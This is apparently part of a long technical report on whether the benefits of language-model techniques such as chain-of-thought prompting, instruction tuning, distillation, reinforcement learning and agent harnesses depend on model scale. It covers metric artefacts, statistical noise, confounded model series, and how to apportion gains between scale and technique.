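If a model has probability p of getting each token right, independently of the others, its score on a five-token answer depends on the metric. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the share of fully correct answers rises from 3% to 17% to 59%, which looks like a sudden improvement. For the same outputs, the expected number of wrong tokens falls linearly, from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5.

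Schaeffer and colleagues found this pattern in the GPT-3 family on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy jumped as the models grew, but the number of token edits needed to correct an answer fell steadily. When they generated more test questions, small models that had seemed to score zero were right slightly more often than chance. They also found that two scoring rules, exact match and ordinary multiple-choice marking, accounted for more than 92% of the jumps that an earlier researcher had listed in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks. They then deliberately produced jumps in small image classifiers by counting a success only when the classifier got every image in a set right.

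Wei and colleagues had already accepted in their 2022 survey of emergent abilities that exact match could disguise gradual progress. They thought this explanation was incomplete because abilities also jumped on classification tasks, which don't require a long answer. But multiple-choice marking is also all-or-nothing. A model gets the point only if it gives the right option the highest probability, so a tiny shift in probability can change the score. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored LaMDA's multiple-choice answers with the Brier score, which measures how far a model's probabilities are from the truth, the jumps disappeared.

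Some jumps do survive a change of metric. Wei, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, a blog post replying to such criticisms, gave an example in which several partial-credit scores rise sharply at the same model size. He also argued that exact match is often what people care about, since someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38 and has no use for 37. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that on MMLU and a similar exam called C-Eval, the Brier score starts to improve at the same point in training as accuracy does. (That point is a level of pretraining loss, not a model size.)

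Berti and colleagues criticise the statistic that Schaeffer and colleagues used to screen BIG-Bench for jumps. It divides the total rise in score by a typical step between neighbouring models. If four models score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the total rise is 85 points and the typical step is 10, so the statistic is 8.5. That is too low to count as a jump, although most people would call the rise from 20% to 90% one. Schaeffer and colleagues claimed only that some reported cases of emergence are artefacts, not that emergence is impossible, and they have good evidence for this.

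### Losses that turn into gains

The metric critique explains why the benefit of an elicitation technique can rise steeply, because the break-even formula for chain of thought contains the same kind of power, qᵏ.

The choice of scale is a weaker explanation when a technique lowers scores in small models and raises them in large ones. Researchers mark the answers by the same rule with and without the technique. Stretching or squeezing the scale changes the size of the difference between two scores, but not which is higher. Wei gave chain-of-thought prompting as an example of emergence for much the same reason.

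A technique can raise a model's multiple-choice score while lowering the average probability the model gives the right option, because both measures are averages over many questions. Suppose a model answering directly gives the right option a probability of 0.45 on each of two yes-or-no questions. After writing out steps, it gives 0.6 on one and 0.1 on the other. Its score rises from none right to one right, while the average probability falls from 0.45 to 0.35. Nobody has shown that this explains the chain-of-thought results, but it could happen with any technique that helps on some questions and hurts on others.

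The treatment of unfinished answers also matters. Wei and colleagues counted an attempt as wrong if the model wrote steps without reaching an answer, as small models often did. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) introduced the prompt "Let's think step by step" and followed it with a second prompt, "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", to make the model give a number. They tested eleven models with up to about 13 billion parameters on the 600 problems of MultiArith. Thinking step by step changed the scores by between −1.7 and +0.9 points, and none of the changes was much more than twice its standard error. Eight of the eleven were losses, so some harm may remain, but it is small. The second prompt may not be the only reason the losses were small, because Kojima and colleagues gave the models no worked examples in this comparison and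 used an easier test set than GSM8K.

### Noise near zero

Small models solve very few GSM8K problems, and chance alone moves such low scores around. If a model's true accuracy is p, its score on n questions has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n)

A score of 5% on the 1,319 questions in the GSM8K test set has a standard error of 0.6 percentage points. The difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 0.85 points if the two runs are independent, so a loss of less than about 1.7 points could easily be chance. This margin is narrower for models that score below 5%.

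By this standard, most of the losses that Wei and colleagues reported on GSM8K are probably real. For six of the seven models below 10 billion parameters, the loss was 2.3 to 4.7 standard errors.

In "Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models", PaLM 8B's score on GSM8K fell from 4.9% to 4.1% with chain-of-thought prompting, a loss of one standard error. An 80% chance of detecting a loss that small would require roughly 10,500 questions, eight times as many as GSM8K has. The model's scores rose on the other four arithmetic benchmarks, including from 4.2% to 15.8% on MultiArith. So PaLM had already crossed the threshold at 8 billion parameters on easier problems, and GSM8K was too hard to show it.

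Smaller test sets give noisier results, and AQuA has only 254 algebra questions. The largest LaMDA model, with 137 billion parameters, fell from 25.5% to 20.6% on AQuA when it wrote out steps. That drop is only 1.3 standard errors, so on its own it is weak evidence that the technique harms LaMDA at that size.

These calculations cover only the chance variation from which questions are in the test. The wording of the prompt adds more, as the three researchers found when they wrote different steps for LaMDA.

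### Series that mix different models

Models in a series can differ in more than size. For GPT-3, Wei and colleagues used three smaller models from OpenAI's "001" generation, but their largest model, text-davinci-002, came from the next generation. Kojima and colleagues note that OpenAI fine-tuned the two generations on different data. The jump in performance between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters could therefore come partly from better training.

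This can be checked with Kojima and colleagues' MultiArith scores. The table shows how many points each model gained when its worked examples included the reasoning steps. The sizes of the fine-tuned models are presumed because OpenAI did not publish them.

| Series | 0.3 billion | 1.3 billion | 6.7 billion | 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-3 | −0.9 | −3.4 | +2.3 | +36.2 |
| Fine-tuned, all 001 | −0.5 | +0.3 | −1.0 | +22.8 |
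| Fine-tuned, largest is 002 | −0.5 | +0.3 | −1.0 | +59.3 |

Using 002 instead of 001 for the largest model more than doubles the gain. However, the gain at 175 billion parameters is large in every row, so the mixed series exaggerated the jump but did not create it.

*On Second Thought, Let's Not Think Step by Step!* (Shaikh, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) avoided the problem by comparing sizes only among 001 models. The paper tested whether step-by-step reasoning makes models rely on stereotypes. In one question, a Mormon man and a Hindu man are talking about their families, and the model has to say which has more than one wife. The right answer is that there isn't enough information.

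On two of the three benchmarks, reasoning did more harm as model size increased. From the smallest model to the largest, it lowered the share of right answers by 6, 14 and 29 points on one benchmark and by 4, 10 and 31 points on the other. On the third, reasoning raised the share by 15 and 21 points for the two smaller models and lowered it by 5 points for the largest.

Shaikh and colleagues also compared three generations of the largest model. Reasoning lowered the average score on the stereotype tests by 11 points for text-davinci-001 and 17.5 for text-davinci-002, but raised it by 2 for text-davinci-003. A change in training reversed the effect, with no known change in size. Putting the 003 model at the top of a series of 001 models would therefore have created a threshold unrelated to scale.

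Even a clean series of models leaves wide gaps between sizes, as the Gopher models did. PaLM 62B is about eight times the size of PaLM 8B, and reducing the gap between successive sizes to a factor of two would take two more models, at about 16 and 31 billion parameters.

One model per size may also be too few. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports that models trained to add numbers, differing only in their random seed (the number that fixes the random choices in training), fell into two clusters, one good and one bad. The clusters remained under a continuous measure of error. If a technique depends on such an ability, testing a single model at each size could misplace the threshold by chance.

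### Five harnesses on four small models

Harness studies have the same problems, and they disagree about whether stronger models gain more or less from a better harness. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (Wang and Huang, 2026) shows how one set of results can support a rise, a fall or a peak in that gain.

The experiment tested five harnesses on four models small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card. Three were Qwen3.5 models with 0.75, 1.9 and 4.7 billion parameters, and the fourth was IBM's Granite 4.2, with 3.7 billion. Each of the 18 tasks required particular files, such as a cleaned table of sensor data and a list of the rejected rows. A program checked the files and scored them from 0 to 1. A run that hit its time limit scored zero.

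Wang and Huang wrote one of the five harnesses, Mingbird, specifically for small models. The other four were OpenCode and mini-swe-agent, which Hu and colleagues had also compared; goose, another full product; and pi, a minimal kit. Mingbird had the highest average at every model size, from 0.664 with the smallest model to 0.968 with the largest.

Much of Mingbird's advantage came from stopping small models from repeating themselves. On one task in pi, the 0.75-billion-parameter model tried to list a folder, but the command failed because the folder's path contained a space. The model sent a listing command 274 times, 273 of them identical, until it ran out of room for more text. With Mingbird, which blocked the repeated calls and cleared part of the history, the same model scored 0.786. Switching off one rule against repetition lowered Mingbird's average score with this model by 0.411, and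 the model then produced none of the files on eight of the 18 tasks. Mingbird's main design feature, a set of checks before it accepts that a task is finished, made no clear difference to the average score at any model size.

Wang and Huang calculated the harness effect in four ways to see whether the choice of harness matters more or less as models grow. The table uses the 15 tasks with a usable run for every harness at every model size.

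| Measure | 0.75 billion | 1.9 billion | 3.7 billion (Granite) | 4.7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best harness minus worst | 0.653 | 0.601 | 0.791 | 0.782 |
| The same, without mini-swe-agent | 0.533 | 0.286 | 0.791 | 0.318 |
| Mingbird minus goose | 0.523 | 0.246 | 0.482 | 0.262 |
| Mingbird minus its best rival | 0.461 | 0.246 | −0.061 | 0.071 |

Mini-swe-agent does badly at every model size, which makes the top row seem to show that harnesses matter more for larger models. The harness requires a shell command in a fixed format in every reply, and with the 4.7-billion-parameter model, 16 of 18 runs still ended in a format error. When the worst score stays close to zero, the gap between best and worst mostly tracks the best score, which rises with any improvement in the model. Without mini-swe-agent, the estimated slope falls from +0.198 per tenfold increase in size to +0.011, though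 neither slope can be distinguished from zero. The same distortion could affect Starace's gap between each model's best and worst harness.

A ceiling has the opposite effect. Mingbird's lead over goose is half as large with the largest model as with the smallest. But with the largest model, both harnesses get full marks on six of the 15 tasks, so no difference can appear there. On the other nine, Mingbird leads by 0.436. Dropping tied tasks always enlarges the average gap, so this figure is not a fair correction, and the comparison needs harder tasks.

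The bottom row also declines, and it is the only one with a clear trend across all four sizes. But the best rival harness varies by column. With the two largest models it is pi, whose average over all 18 tasks rises from 0.172 with the smallest model to 0.893 with the largest. Mingbird's lead shrinks mainly because pi improves so much with larger models.

The peak at 3.7 billion parameters in the second and third rows comes from Granite. OpenCode scored zero with Granite, often because it ran out of time, but scored 0.295 with the smaller Qwen model in the adjacent column. Without the Granite column, the peak disappears. The lead over goose then drops between the two smallest models and barely changes after that, which is too little to establish a trend.

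Wang and Huang conclude that their data can't show how the harness effect changes with model size. They set three conditions for any study that claims to show this: no harness in the comparison should fail at every size, the tasks should still be hard enough for the largest model, and the study should either include at least two model families at every size or measure the trend within a single family.

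Their finding that harnesses differ greatly at a given model size is better supported, but it also has limits. They wrote the tasks, the scoring program and the winning harness. Mingbird's average with the smallest model was 0.664, 0.503 and 0.431 in three rounds of the same test, though its lead over goose was similar in the two rounds that included both (0.508 and 0.476). The program mostly checked whether files existed and contained certain words. Two people reviewed 34 outputs that had received full marks, and both judged the content wrong in eight of them.

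Whether a run ended normally would have been an even worse measure of success. Of 357 usable runs, 127 produced none of the requested files, and 85 of those 127 ended normally. Counting a normal ending as success would have hidden much of the difference between harnesses.

### What a convincing test needs

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, calls an emergence claim stronger when it survives changes of metric, data subset and prompt, and a check of the mechanism. For a claim that a technique starts to help at a certain scale, the cases above suggest a more specific list:

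- Scores with and without the technique, on the same questions, for every model.
- Models that differ in size but share a training recipe, with a second family to show whether the threshold is general.
- Sizes close together around the suspected threshold, and more than one training run at each where the cost allows.
- Enough questions to tell a small loss from no effect.
- Tasks that the smallest model sometimes solves and the largest sometimes fails.
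- A baseline chosen in advance that works at every size.
- More than one scoring rule and prompt, with unfinished answers counted separately from wrong ones.

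## How training lets smaller models benefit

Several size thresholds have fallen because developers found better ways to train small models. The earliest clear case is instruction tuning, which fine-tunes a model on many tasks phrased as instructions so that it can follow instructions for tasks it wasn't trained on.

### Instruction tuning

Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, collected 62 datasets covering 12 kinds of task and wrote ten instruction templates for each dataset. They fine-tuned LaMDA on some kinds of task to produce FLAN, then tested it on the kinds they had held back. Tuning substantially improved scores on the unfamiliar tasks for models with 68 billion and 137 billion parameters, but lowered them for models with 422 million, 2 billion and 8 billion. The researchers tentatively suggested that learning roughly 40 tasks used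 up a small model's capacity, leaving no room for new ones.

Within about a year, other groups had made instruction tuning work in much smaller models. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021) introduced T0, whose 11-billion-parameter version often beat models many times its size. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) found that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter version of OpenAI's InstructGPT to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Google's Flan-T5 followed in late 2022. *The Flan Collection* (2023) reports that the 3-billion-parameter version of Flan-T5 scored 52.4% on the MMLU exam with a few examples in the prompt, while OPT-IML-Max, another instruction-tuned model, scored 47.1% with 175 billion parameters.

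Wei and Bosma's team compared each tuned model with its own untuned version, and none of these comparisons does quite the same. But people would hardly have preferred an untuned 1.3-billion-parameter model to GPT-3, so tuning must have helped at that size.

The newer models differed from FLAN in several ways. T0 and Flan-T5 build on T5, which has an encoder that reads the prompt and a separate decoder that writes the answer. FLAN builds on LaMDA, which has only a decoder. In their survey of emergent abilities, Wei and colleagues noted that encoder-decoder models typically do better after fine-tuning. Architecture can't be the whole explanation, because InstructGPT has the same decoder-only design as GPT-3. OpenAI trained InstructGPT with human feedback, in which people judged the model's answers and reinforcement learning made the preferred kinds more likely. It also tested the model on the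 sort of prompts its customers sent, whereas the FLAN test measured accuracy on kinds of task that the model had not practised. A small model could therefore improve on the first test while getting worse on the second.

The number and variety of tasks also mattered, and the evidence for this is cleaner. Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned the same 3-billion-parameter T5 separately on the 2021 FLAN tasks and on their own collection of 1,836 tasks. Without examples in the prompt, the model scored 41.4% on MMLU after training on the FLAN tasks and 50.3% after training on the new collection. When they left out the tasks they had made by swapping questions and answers, the score fell to 41.7%.

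Their results also count against the capacity explanation. They tuned five sizes of T5 on between 8 and 1,836 tasks, and only the smallest model's MMLU score peaked before the full set. T5-Base, with 220 million parameters, was still improving. If 40 tasks could fill the capacity of a model with 8 billion parameters, 1,836 should have overwhelmed one with 220 million. Capacity does seem to limit performance on tasks included in the training, though. Scores on those tasks peaked when models were trained on about 200 tasks and then declined, less so in larger models.

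### Learning from a larger model's solutions

Fine-tuning on solutions written by a larger model similarly let small models benefit from chains of thought. In *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers*, Ho, Schmid and Yun (2022) prompted the 175-billion-parameter text-davinci-002 to think step by step through training questions. They kept the solutions that reached the right answer and fine-tuned smaller GPT-3 models on them.

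The table compares asking the 6.7-billion-parameter model to think step by step, fine-tuning it on answers alone, and fine-tuning models of three sizes on the teacher's solutions. All figures are percentages of questions answered correctly.

| Task | Prompt only, 6.7B | Answers only, 6.7B | Solutions, 0.3B | Solutions, 1.3B | Solutions, 6.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith | 5.0 | 15.0 | 6.1 | 13.3 | 33.3 |
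| GSM8K | 2.4 | 6.1 | 3.1 | 4.7 | 6.8 |
| SVAMP | 1.3 | 20.7 | 5.0 | 8.0 | 12.7 |
| Working out dates | 15.3 | 14.4 | 17.1 | 38.7 | 60.4 |
| Tracking swapped objects | 31.1 | 33.8 | 49.3 | 52.4 | 64.4 |
| CommonsenseQA | 20.0 | 76.2 | 32.7 | 43.1 | 56.8 |

The answers-only column is the fair baseline because it separates the effect of the written steps from that of fine-tuning in general. Compared with that baseline, training on the steps helped the 6.7-billion-parameter model on seven of the study's twelve tasks and hurt it on five. The losses were on everyday knowledge and short arithmetic problems, where prompting for steps had never helped much either. The gain on GSM8K was about eight problems and could easily be chance. The teacher solved only 40% of GSM8K, so the filter must have discarded much of the training material.

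Training students on more solutions per question raised their accuracy substantially. With up to 64 different solutions to each MultiArith problem, accuracy rose to 23.9% at 0.3 billion parameters and 53.3% at 6.7 billion. On SVAMP, the same method raised the largest student's accuracy from 12.7%, which was below the result of answer-only training, to 30.3%, which was above it.

Magister, Mallinson and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching Small Language Models to Reason*, had more success on GSM8K. They used PaLM 540B to write step-by-step solutions for training, and showing it the correct answer first raised the share of usable solutions from 60% to 79%. An 11-billion-parameter T5 scored 8.1% when fine-tuned on answers alone and 22.0% when fine-tuned on PaLM's solutions. A 220-million-parameter T5 fine-tuned on the solutions matched the 8.1% that the larger model scored with answers alone.

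Correcting the arithmetic with a calculator raised the 11-billion-parameter T5's score from 22.0% to 38.2%. The same correction had added only 3.5 points for LaMDA 137B, so T5 had apparently learned to lay out a solution faster than it learned to do the arithmetic.

The smaller models also needed a minimum amount of training data to benefit. T5 scored 6.3%, below the answer-only baseline, when trained on 213 of PaLM's solutions, and 11.2% when trained on 1,067. Santillana's tiny models likewise began to name the right tool only after training on thousands of example tool calls.

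Distilled steps helped less on questions that depend on knowledge. On StrategyQA, Magister and colleagues' model scored 68.1% when trained on answers only, 67.2% with PaLM's steps and 63.8% with GPT-3's. (The paper's text reports a rise to 72.0%, but its results table gives that figure for steps written by people.) Li, Hessel and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Chain-of-Thought Distillation*, do report gains on commonsense questions for models with 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and found it essential to sample many solutions per question.

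### Long solutions and short ones

By 2025 the best teachers were reasoning models, whose solutions are long and full of rechecking. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2025) tested whether small students could learn from such solutions. The study fine-tuned ten instruction-tuned models on solutions to 7,500 competition problems. The reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview wrote one set of solutions, and Qwen2.5-32B wrote a set of shorter ones. Each model's score is its average over five mathematics benchmarks.

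| Student | Short solutions (%) | Long solutions (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 19.5 | 14.8 | −4.7 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 34.2 | 27.0 | −7.1 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 43.4 | 40.3 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 47.2 | 48.9 | +1.7 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 54.3 | 59.2 | +4.9 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 59.3 | 73.0 | +13.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 19.5 | 15.8 | −3.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 33.1 | 32.5 | −0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.5 | 35.2 | +3.7 |
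| Llama 3.3 70B | 54.3 | 58.2 | +3.8 |

In both families, the sign changes somewhere between 3 billion and 7 or 8 billion parameters. The differences near that point are unreliable because one benchmark, AIME 2024, has only 30 problems but counts for a fifth of the average, so a single problem moves the average by 0.7 points. That effect is much too small to explain the trend across the Qwen models.

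The crossing point also depends on how much the student already knows and on the mix of long and short solutions in its training data. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen with extra mathematical training lost much less from long solutions than the general model of the same size. When Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 3B on one long solution for every four short ones, it scored 45.9%, higher than with either kind alone.

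Training on long solutions can also work if there are enough examples. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes fine-tuning a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 800,000 samples generated with R1. The fine-tuned model scored 28.9% on AIME 2024, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o. DeepSeek did not test training on short solutions, so this doesn't contradict Li and colleagues, but it shows that a model of that size can learn to reason at length.

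### Distillation against reinforcement learning

A small model could also learn to reason without a teacher, through reinforcement learning on its own attempts. DeepSeek compared the two methods on the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B. The model scored 47.0% on AIME 2024 after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, and 72.6% when fine-tuned on R1's solutions instead.

Part of the gap comes from the reinforcement learning recipe. *DAPO* (2025) started from the same base model and reached 30% with a plain version of the standard algorithm and 50% with an improved one, in half as many steps as DeepSeek used. That is still well short of 72.6%. But *Scale or Reason?* (2025) cites a similar comparison by the French company Mistral, with a 24-billion-parameter model, in which distillation led by less than two points on average (60.7% to 58.9%).

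Distillation can also need little data. The training set in *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) consisted of R1's responses to 920 past AIME problems, including the roughly 15% that were wrong. But the comparison leaves out the reinforcement learning needed to train the teacher, R1, which has 671 billion parameters.

### The floor under reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning of this kind can only strengthen what a model sometimes does already. In GRPO, the algorithm behind R1, the model writes a group of answers to each question and a program gives each answer a reward, typically 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The algorithm then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. If the answers in a group are all wrong or all right, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that question.

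Suppose that the model solves a question with probability p on each attempt. The chance that a group contains both right and wrong answers is

1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G

In a group of eight attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 83% if the success rate per attempt, p, is 0.2, but only 15% if p is 0.02. Groups of 64 raise the 15% to 73%. More attempts can therefore partly make up for a weak model, but not if p is zero. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) tested this prediction by training a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on GSM8K, and found that the success rate barely changed on questions where it started at zero.

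Average accuracy is an imperfect guide to whether training will work. A model with a 2% chance of solving each question gets some training signal, but a model that always solves the same 2% of questions and never solves the rest gets none, even though both average 2%.

The model in *L20-Edu-135M* (Li, 2026) seems to have been too weak to benefit from reinforcement learning. It has 135 million parameters and was pretrained on about 13 billion tokens. Before reinforcement learning, it solved 24 of the 1,319 GSM8K test problems. Afterwards it solved 21, and in a second run with longer answers, 16. These drops are small enough to be chance, but there was clearly no gain. The paper suggests that right answers were too rare to learn from, but notes that the training settings or trouble extracting answers could also be responsible. In the second run, the model gave a recognisable answer to only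 76% of the problems.

Yet Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, got clear gains on the same benchmark, GSM8K, with models of almost the same size. They pretrained 150-million-parameter models from scratch on mathematical text, including TinyGSM, a set of 12.3 million problems with solutions written as short programs. Reinforcement learning then raised their scores, and the models that had seen the most TinyGSM gained the most and ended highest. Within one pass over the training questions, a typical model stopped mixing styles and wrote almost only TinyGSM-style programs. Reinforcement learning could settle on a style that worked only if the base model already had one. With one pretraining mixture that contained more of a different dataset, the model settled on a worse style and its accuracy fell.

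Results at other sizes also depend on preparation:

- At 0.8 billion parameters, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) raised a Qwen3.5 model's average on seven question-answering benchmarks from 9.2% to between 27.1% and 30.7%, without distillation. The all-or-nothing reward did worst, even on the exact-match score it rewards. Partial credit may help because it separates one wrong answer from another, though the paper doesn't establish this.
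- At 1.5 billion, *Technical Report* (2025) found that reinforcement learning usually made a Qwen2.5 model worse at writing Q, a specialised programming language. But *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey, describes a model of the same size that improved on competition mathematics until it beat OpenAI's o1-preview. It had started from a distilled model.
- At 7 billion, DeepSeek's early attempts brought no meaningful gain on AIME, and the model began to repeat itself as its answers grew longer. A later attempt with Qwen2-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, reached 22.3%, compared with 7.9% for the instruction-tuned version from Alibaba.

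DeepSeek concluded from its early failures that reinforcement learning needs a sufficiently large base model, but its own result with Qwen2-Math suggests that the right preparation can substitute for size. *Reinforcement Learning for Out-of-Distribution Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models to assign hospital billing codes, which ordinary training text seldom covers. With reinforcement learning alone, the models quickly learned the required format but never produced correct codes. After fine-tuning on examples, reinforcement learning worked, and larger models generally did better.

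### From 540 billion parameters to 0.6 billion

The table compares PaLM's 2022 score on GSM8K with those of much smaller models. All of the models wrote out their steps. The Qwen3 figures come from Alibaba's own report. The last row comes from *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

| Model | Year of result | Parameters | Method | GSM8K (%) |
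|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | 2022 | 540 billion | Worked examples in the prompt | 56.9 |
| T5 | 2022 | 11 billion | Fine-tuning on PaLM's solutions | 22.0 |
| Qwen3 base | 2025 | 0.6 billion | Worked examples in the prompt | 59.6 |
| Qwen3 base | 2025 | 4 billion | Worked examples in the prompt | 87.8 |
| Qwen2.5 | 2025 | 3 billion | Fine-tuning on short solutions | 82.0 |
| Llama 3.2 | 2025 | 3 billion | Fine-tuning on short solutions | 77.5 |
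| Llama 3.2 | 2026 | 3 billion | Reinforcement learning | 66.0 |

The two Llama scores come from different tests, so they are a poor basis for comparing the two methods. Untrained models of 2 to 4 billion parameters scored only 40% to 63% in the 2026 test.

The smallest Qwen3 matches the largest PaLM with 900 times fewer parameters, though with only about 19 times less training compute. The small Qwen3 very probably benefits from writing out steps, since the much larger Qwen2.5 7B scored 23.1% when Kurtulush made it answer directly. PaLM gained nothing from writing out steps on GSM8K at 8 billion parameters, so the number of parameters a model needs to benefit has fallen at least thirteenfold.

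It is harder to tell whether the threshold for gaining from written steps has fallen in terms of training compute. The smallest Qwen3 took about as much compute to train as the 68-billion-parameter LaMDA, the smallest LaMDA that gained from written steps. But with those steps, that LaMDA scored 8.2% and Qwen3 scored 59.6%, so models now do far better for the same compute.

Better data explains some of this. In *MobileLLM-R1*, Zhao, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a 950-million-parameter model on 4.2 trillion carefully chosen tokens, using about 2.4 × 10²² FLOP. The model matched or beat the smallest Qwen3 on several reasoning benchmarks with less than a fifth of the compute. It scored 15.5% on AIME, while OLMo-2, with 1.48 billion parameters, scored 0.6%. Training after pretraining contributed to these results, as well as the choice of pretraining text.

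The effect of distillation is hard to separate from that of better data, because larger models wrote much of the better data. GPT-3.5 wrote the solutions in TinyGSM, and Llama 3.1 405B wrote those in another dataset used in *Echo Chamber*. A base model pretrained on such text has in effect been distilled, even if nobody describes it that way. The clearest measure of distillation alone is DeepSeek's comparison, in which distillation raised the score 25.6 points more than reinforcement learning did on the same base model.

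Contamination, where test questions or close copies appear in the training text, could also inflate the newer scores. GSM8K has been public since 2021, and its answers include written solutions, so a leak could raise the score with written steps more than the score without them. Alibaba has not disclosed the synthetic mathematics data it used for Qwen, so outsiders cannot check for contamination. TinyGSM is derived from GSM8K's training questions, which is fair practice, but it prepares a model specifically for that style of problem.

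Contamination is unlikely to be the main cause, however, because it would have to account for 51 of the smallest Qwen3's 59.6 points to bring that model down to LaMDA's level. Gains from reasoning training also largely persist on newer tests. DeepSeek's version of Qwen2-Math-7B scored 22.3% on AIME 2024 and 18.1% on AIME 2025, which appeared after the base model. The ordinary instruction-tuned version fell from 7.9% to 4.6%, so the gap between them hardly changed.

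### What a threshold belongs to

A technique's benefit depends on a model's training as well as its scale, which the notation B(S) leaves out. Asking the 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 to think step by step barely improved its score on MultiArith. The same pretrained model scored 18 points higher after training on written solutions than after training on bare answers. Two 7-billion-parameter models responded quite differently to reinforcement learning because they had learned different things beforehand.

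The model size at which a technique starts to help therefore depends on the model, its training recipe, the technique and the kind of task. Size still matters when the recipe is fixed, since Ho and colleagues' student models nearly always improved with size, as did most of DeepSeek's distilled models. The familiar threshold of 100 billion parameters for chain of thought is best read as a rough description of 2022 models prompted with a few worked examples and tested on multi-step problems.

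## Whether gains from scale and gains from technique can be separated

Whether gains from scale and gains from technique can be separated depends on what "separated" means. Each can be measured while the other is held fixed, since an experimenter can run the same model with and without a technique, or run two sizes of model with the same technique. But when both change at once and their effects interact, there is no uniquely correct way to divide the total gain between them. It is also often impossible to tell from the historical record how much each contributed, because developers scaled up their models and improved their techniques in the same years, though some experiments get around this.

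### Four scores from PaLM

The table uses the GSM8K scores that Wei and colleagues reported for the smallest and largest PaLM models.

| | Answer only (%) | With steps (%) | Effect of steps (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 8B | 4.9 | 4.1 | −0.8 |
| PaLM 540B | 17.9 | 56.9 | +39.0 |
| Effect of scale (points) | +13.0 | +52.8 | |

Each of the four effects in the margins is measured with one factor held fixed. Scaling up PaLM unambiguously adds 13.0 points if the model answers directly and 52.8 if it writes out steps.

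How much of the total gain, from 4.9% to 56.9%, came from scale depends on which change is counted first. Counting scale first attributes 13.0 of the 52.0 points to scale and the other 39.0 to the written steps. Counting the steps first attributes −0.8 points to the steps and 52.8 to scale. The two answers differ by 39.8 points, which is how much more the steps help the large model than the small one. This interaction requires both scale and the steps.

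The order of discovery doesn't settle how to divide the gain between scale and technique, because the scores in the table would be the same whichever came first. Large models already existed when researchers found chain-of-thought prompting, so a chronological account would credit the reasoning steps with 39 points. If someone had tried the technique only on an 8-billion-parameter model, they would have recorded a slight loss and might have dropped the idea.

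A common compromise is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's winnings among its members. It averages each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors can be added. This credits scale with (13.0 + 52.8) / 2 = 32.9 points and the steps with (−0.8 + 39.0) / 2 = 19.1, which add up to the total gain of 52.0.

With two factors, this rule splits the interaction in half. The four scores don't justify an equal split. It follows from the rule's requirement that factors with interchangeable contributions be treated equally, which may be a fair way for business partners to divide a profit but isn't a finding about language models. An analyst could just as well report 13.0 points for scale alone, −0.8 for steps alone and 39.8 for their interaction. A developer deciding whether to use the steps with a particular model needs their effect on that model, which is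 −0.8 for the small model and 39.0 for the large one, rather than the average of 19.1.

The Shapley shares also depend on how many factors the analyst counts. Scale combines parameters and training text. If the whole 39.8-point interaction required more parameters, more text and written steps together, treating these as three factors would split it into thirds. The steps' share would then fall from 19.1 points to 12.5 with no change in any score. Published analyses count factors differently. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, divided progress among algorithms, compute and data. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used four factors: the number of parameters, the amount of data, and how efficiently models use each.

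### Interactions that depend on the unit

A gain can be measured in percentage points or in other units, such as the log-odds of a correct answer, ln(p / (1 − p)), which stretch the scale near 0% and 100%. In log-odds, going from 1% to 2% is about as large a gain as going from 50% to 67%.

In these units, written steps lower PaLM's score by 0.19 at 8 billion parameters and raise it by 1.80 at 540 billion. The total gain from scale and steps together is 3.24. Under the Shapley value, scale accounts for 2.44 of this and the steps for 0.81. The steps' share is therefore 25%, compared with 37% when the gain is measured in percentage points.

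Some interactions between scale and technique disappear when gains are measured in a different unit, and statisticians call these interactions removable. Between PaLM 62B and PaLM 540B, the interaction seems large in percentage points, since the steps add 20.3 points to the smaller model's score and 39.0 to the larger model's. But the steps multiply the smaller model's score by 3.1 (from 9.6% to 29.9%) and the larger model's by 3.2, while scale multiplies the score by about 1.9 with or without steps. Measured as ratios, the two contributions separate cleanly, and the order in which they are counted hardly matters.

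No change of unit can remove the interaction between technique and scale in the results for PaLM 8B and PaLM 540B. The technique lowers the 8B model's score from 4.9% to 4.1% and raises the 540B model's score from 17.9% to 56.9%. A change of unit can't make these two effects equal, because it can't reverse which of two scores is higher. The same argument applies if the technique has exactly zero effect on the small model. A technique with a scale threshold, as the 2022 survey of emergent abilities defined it, therefore always has an interaction with scale that no change of unit can remove.

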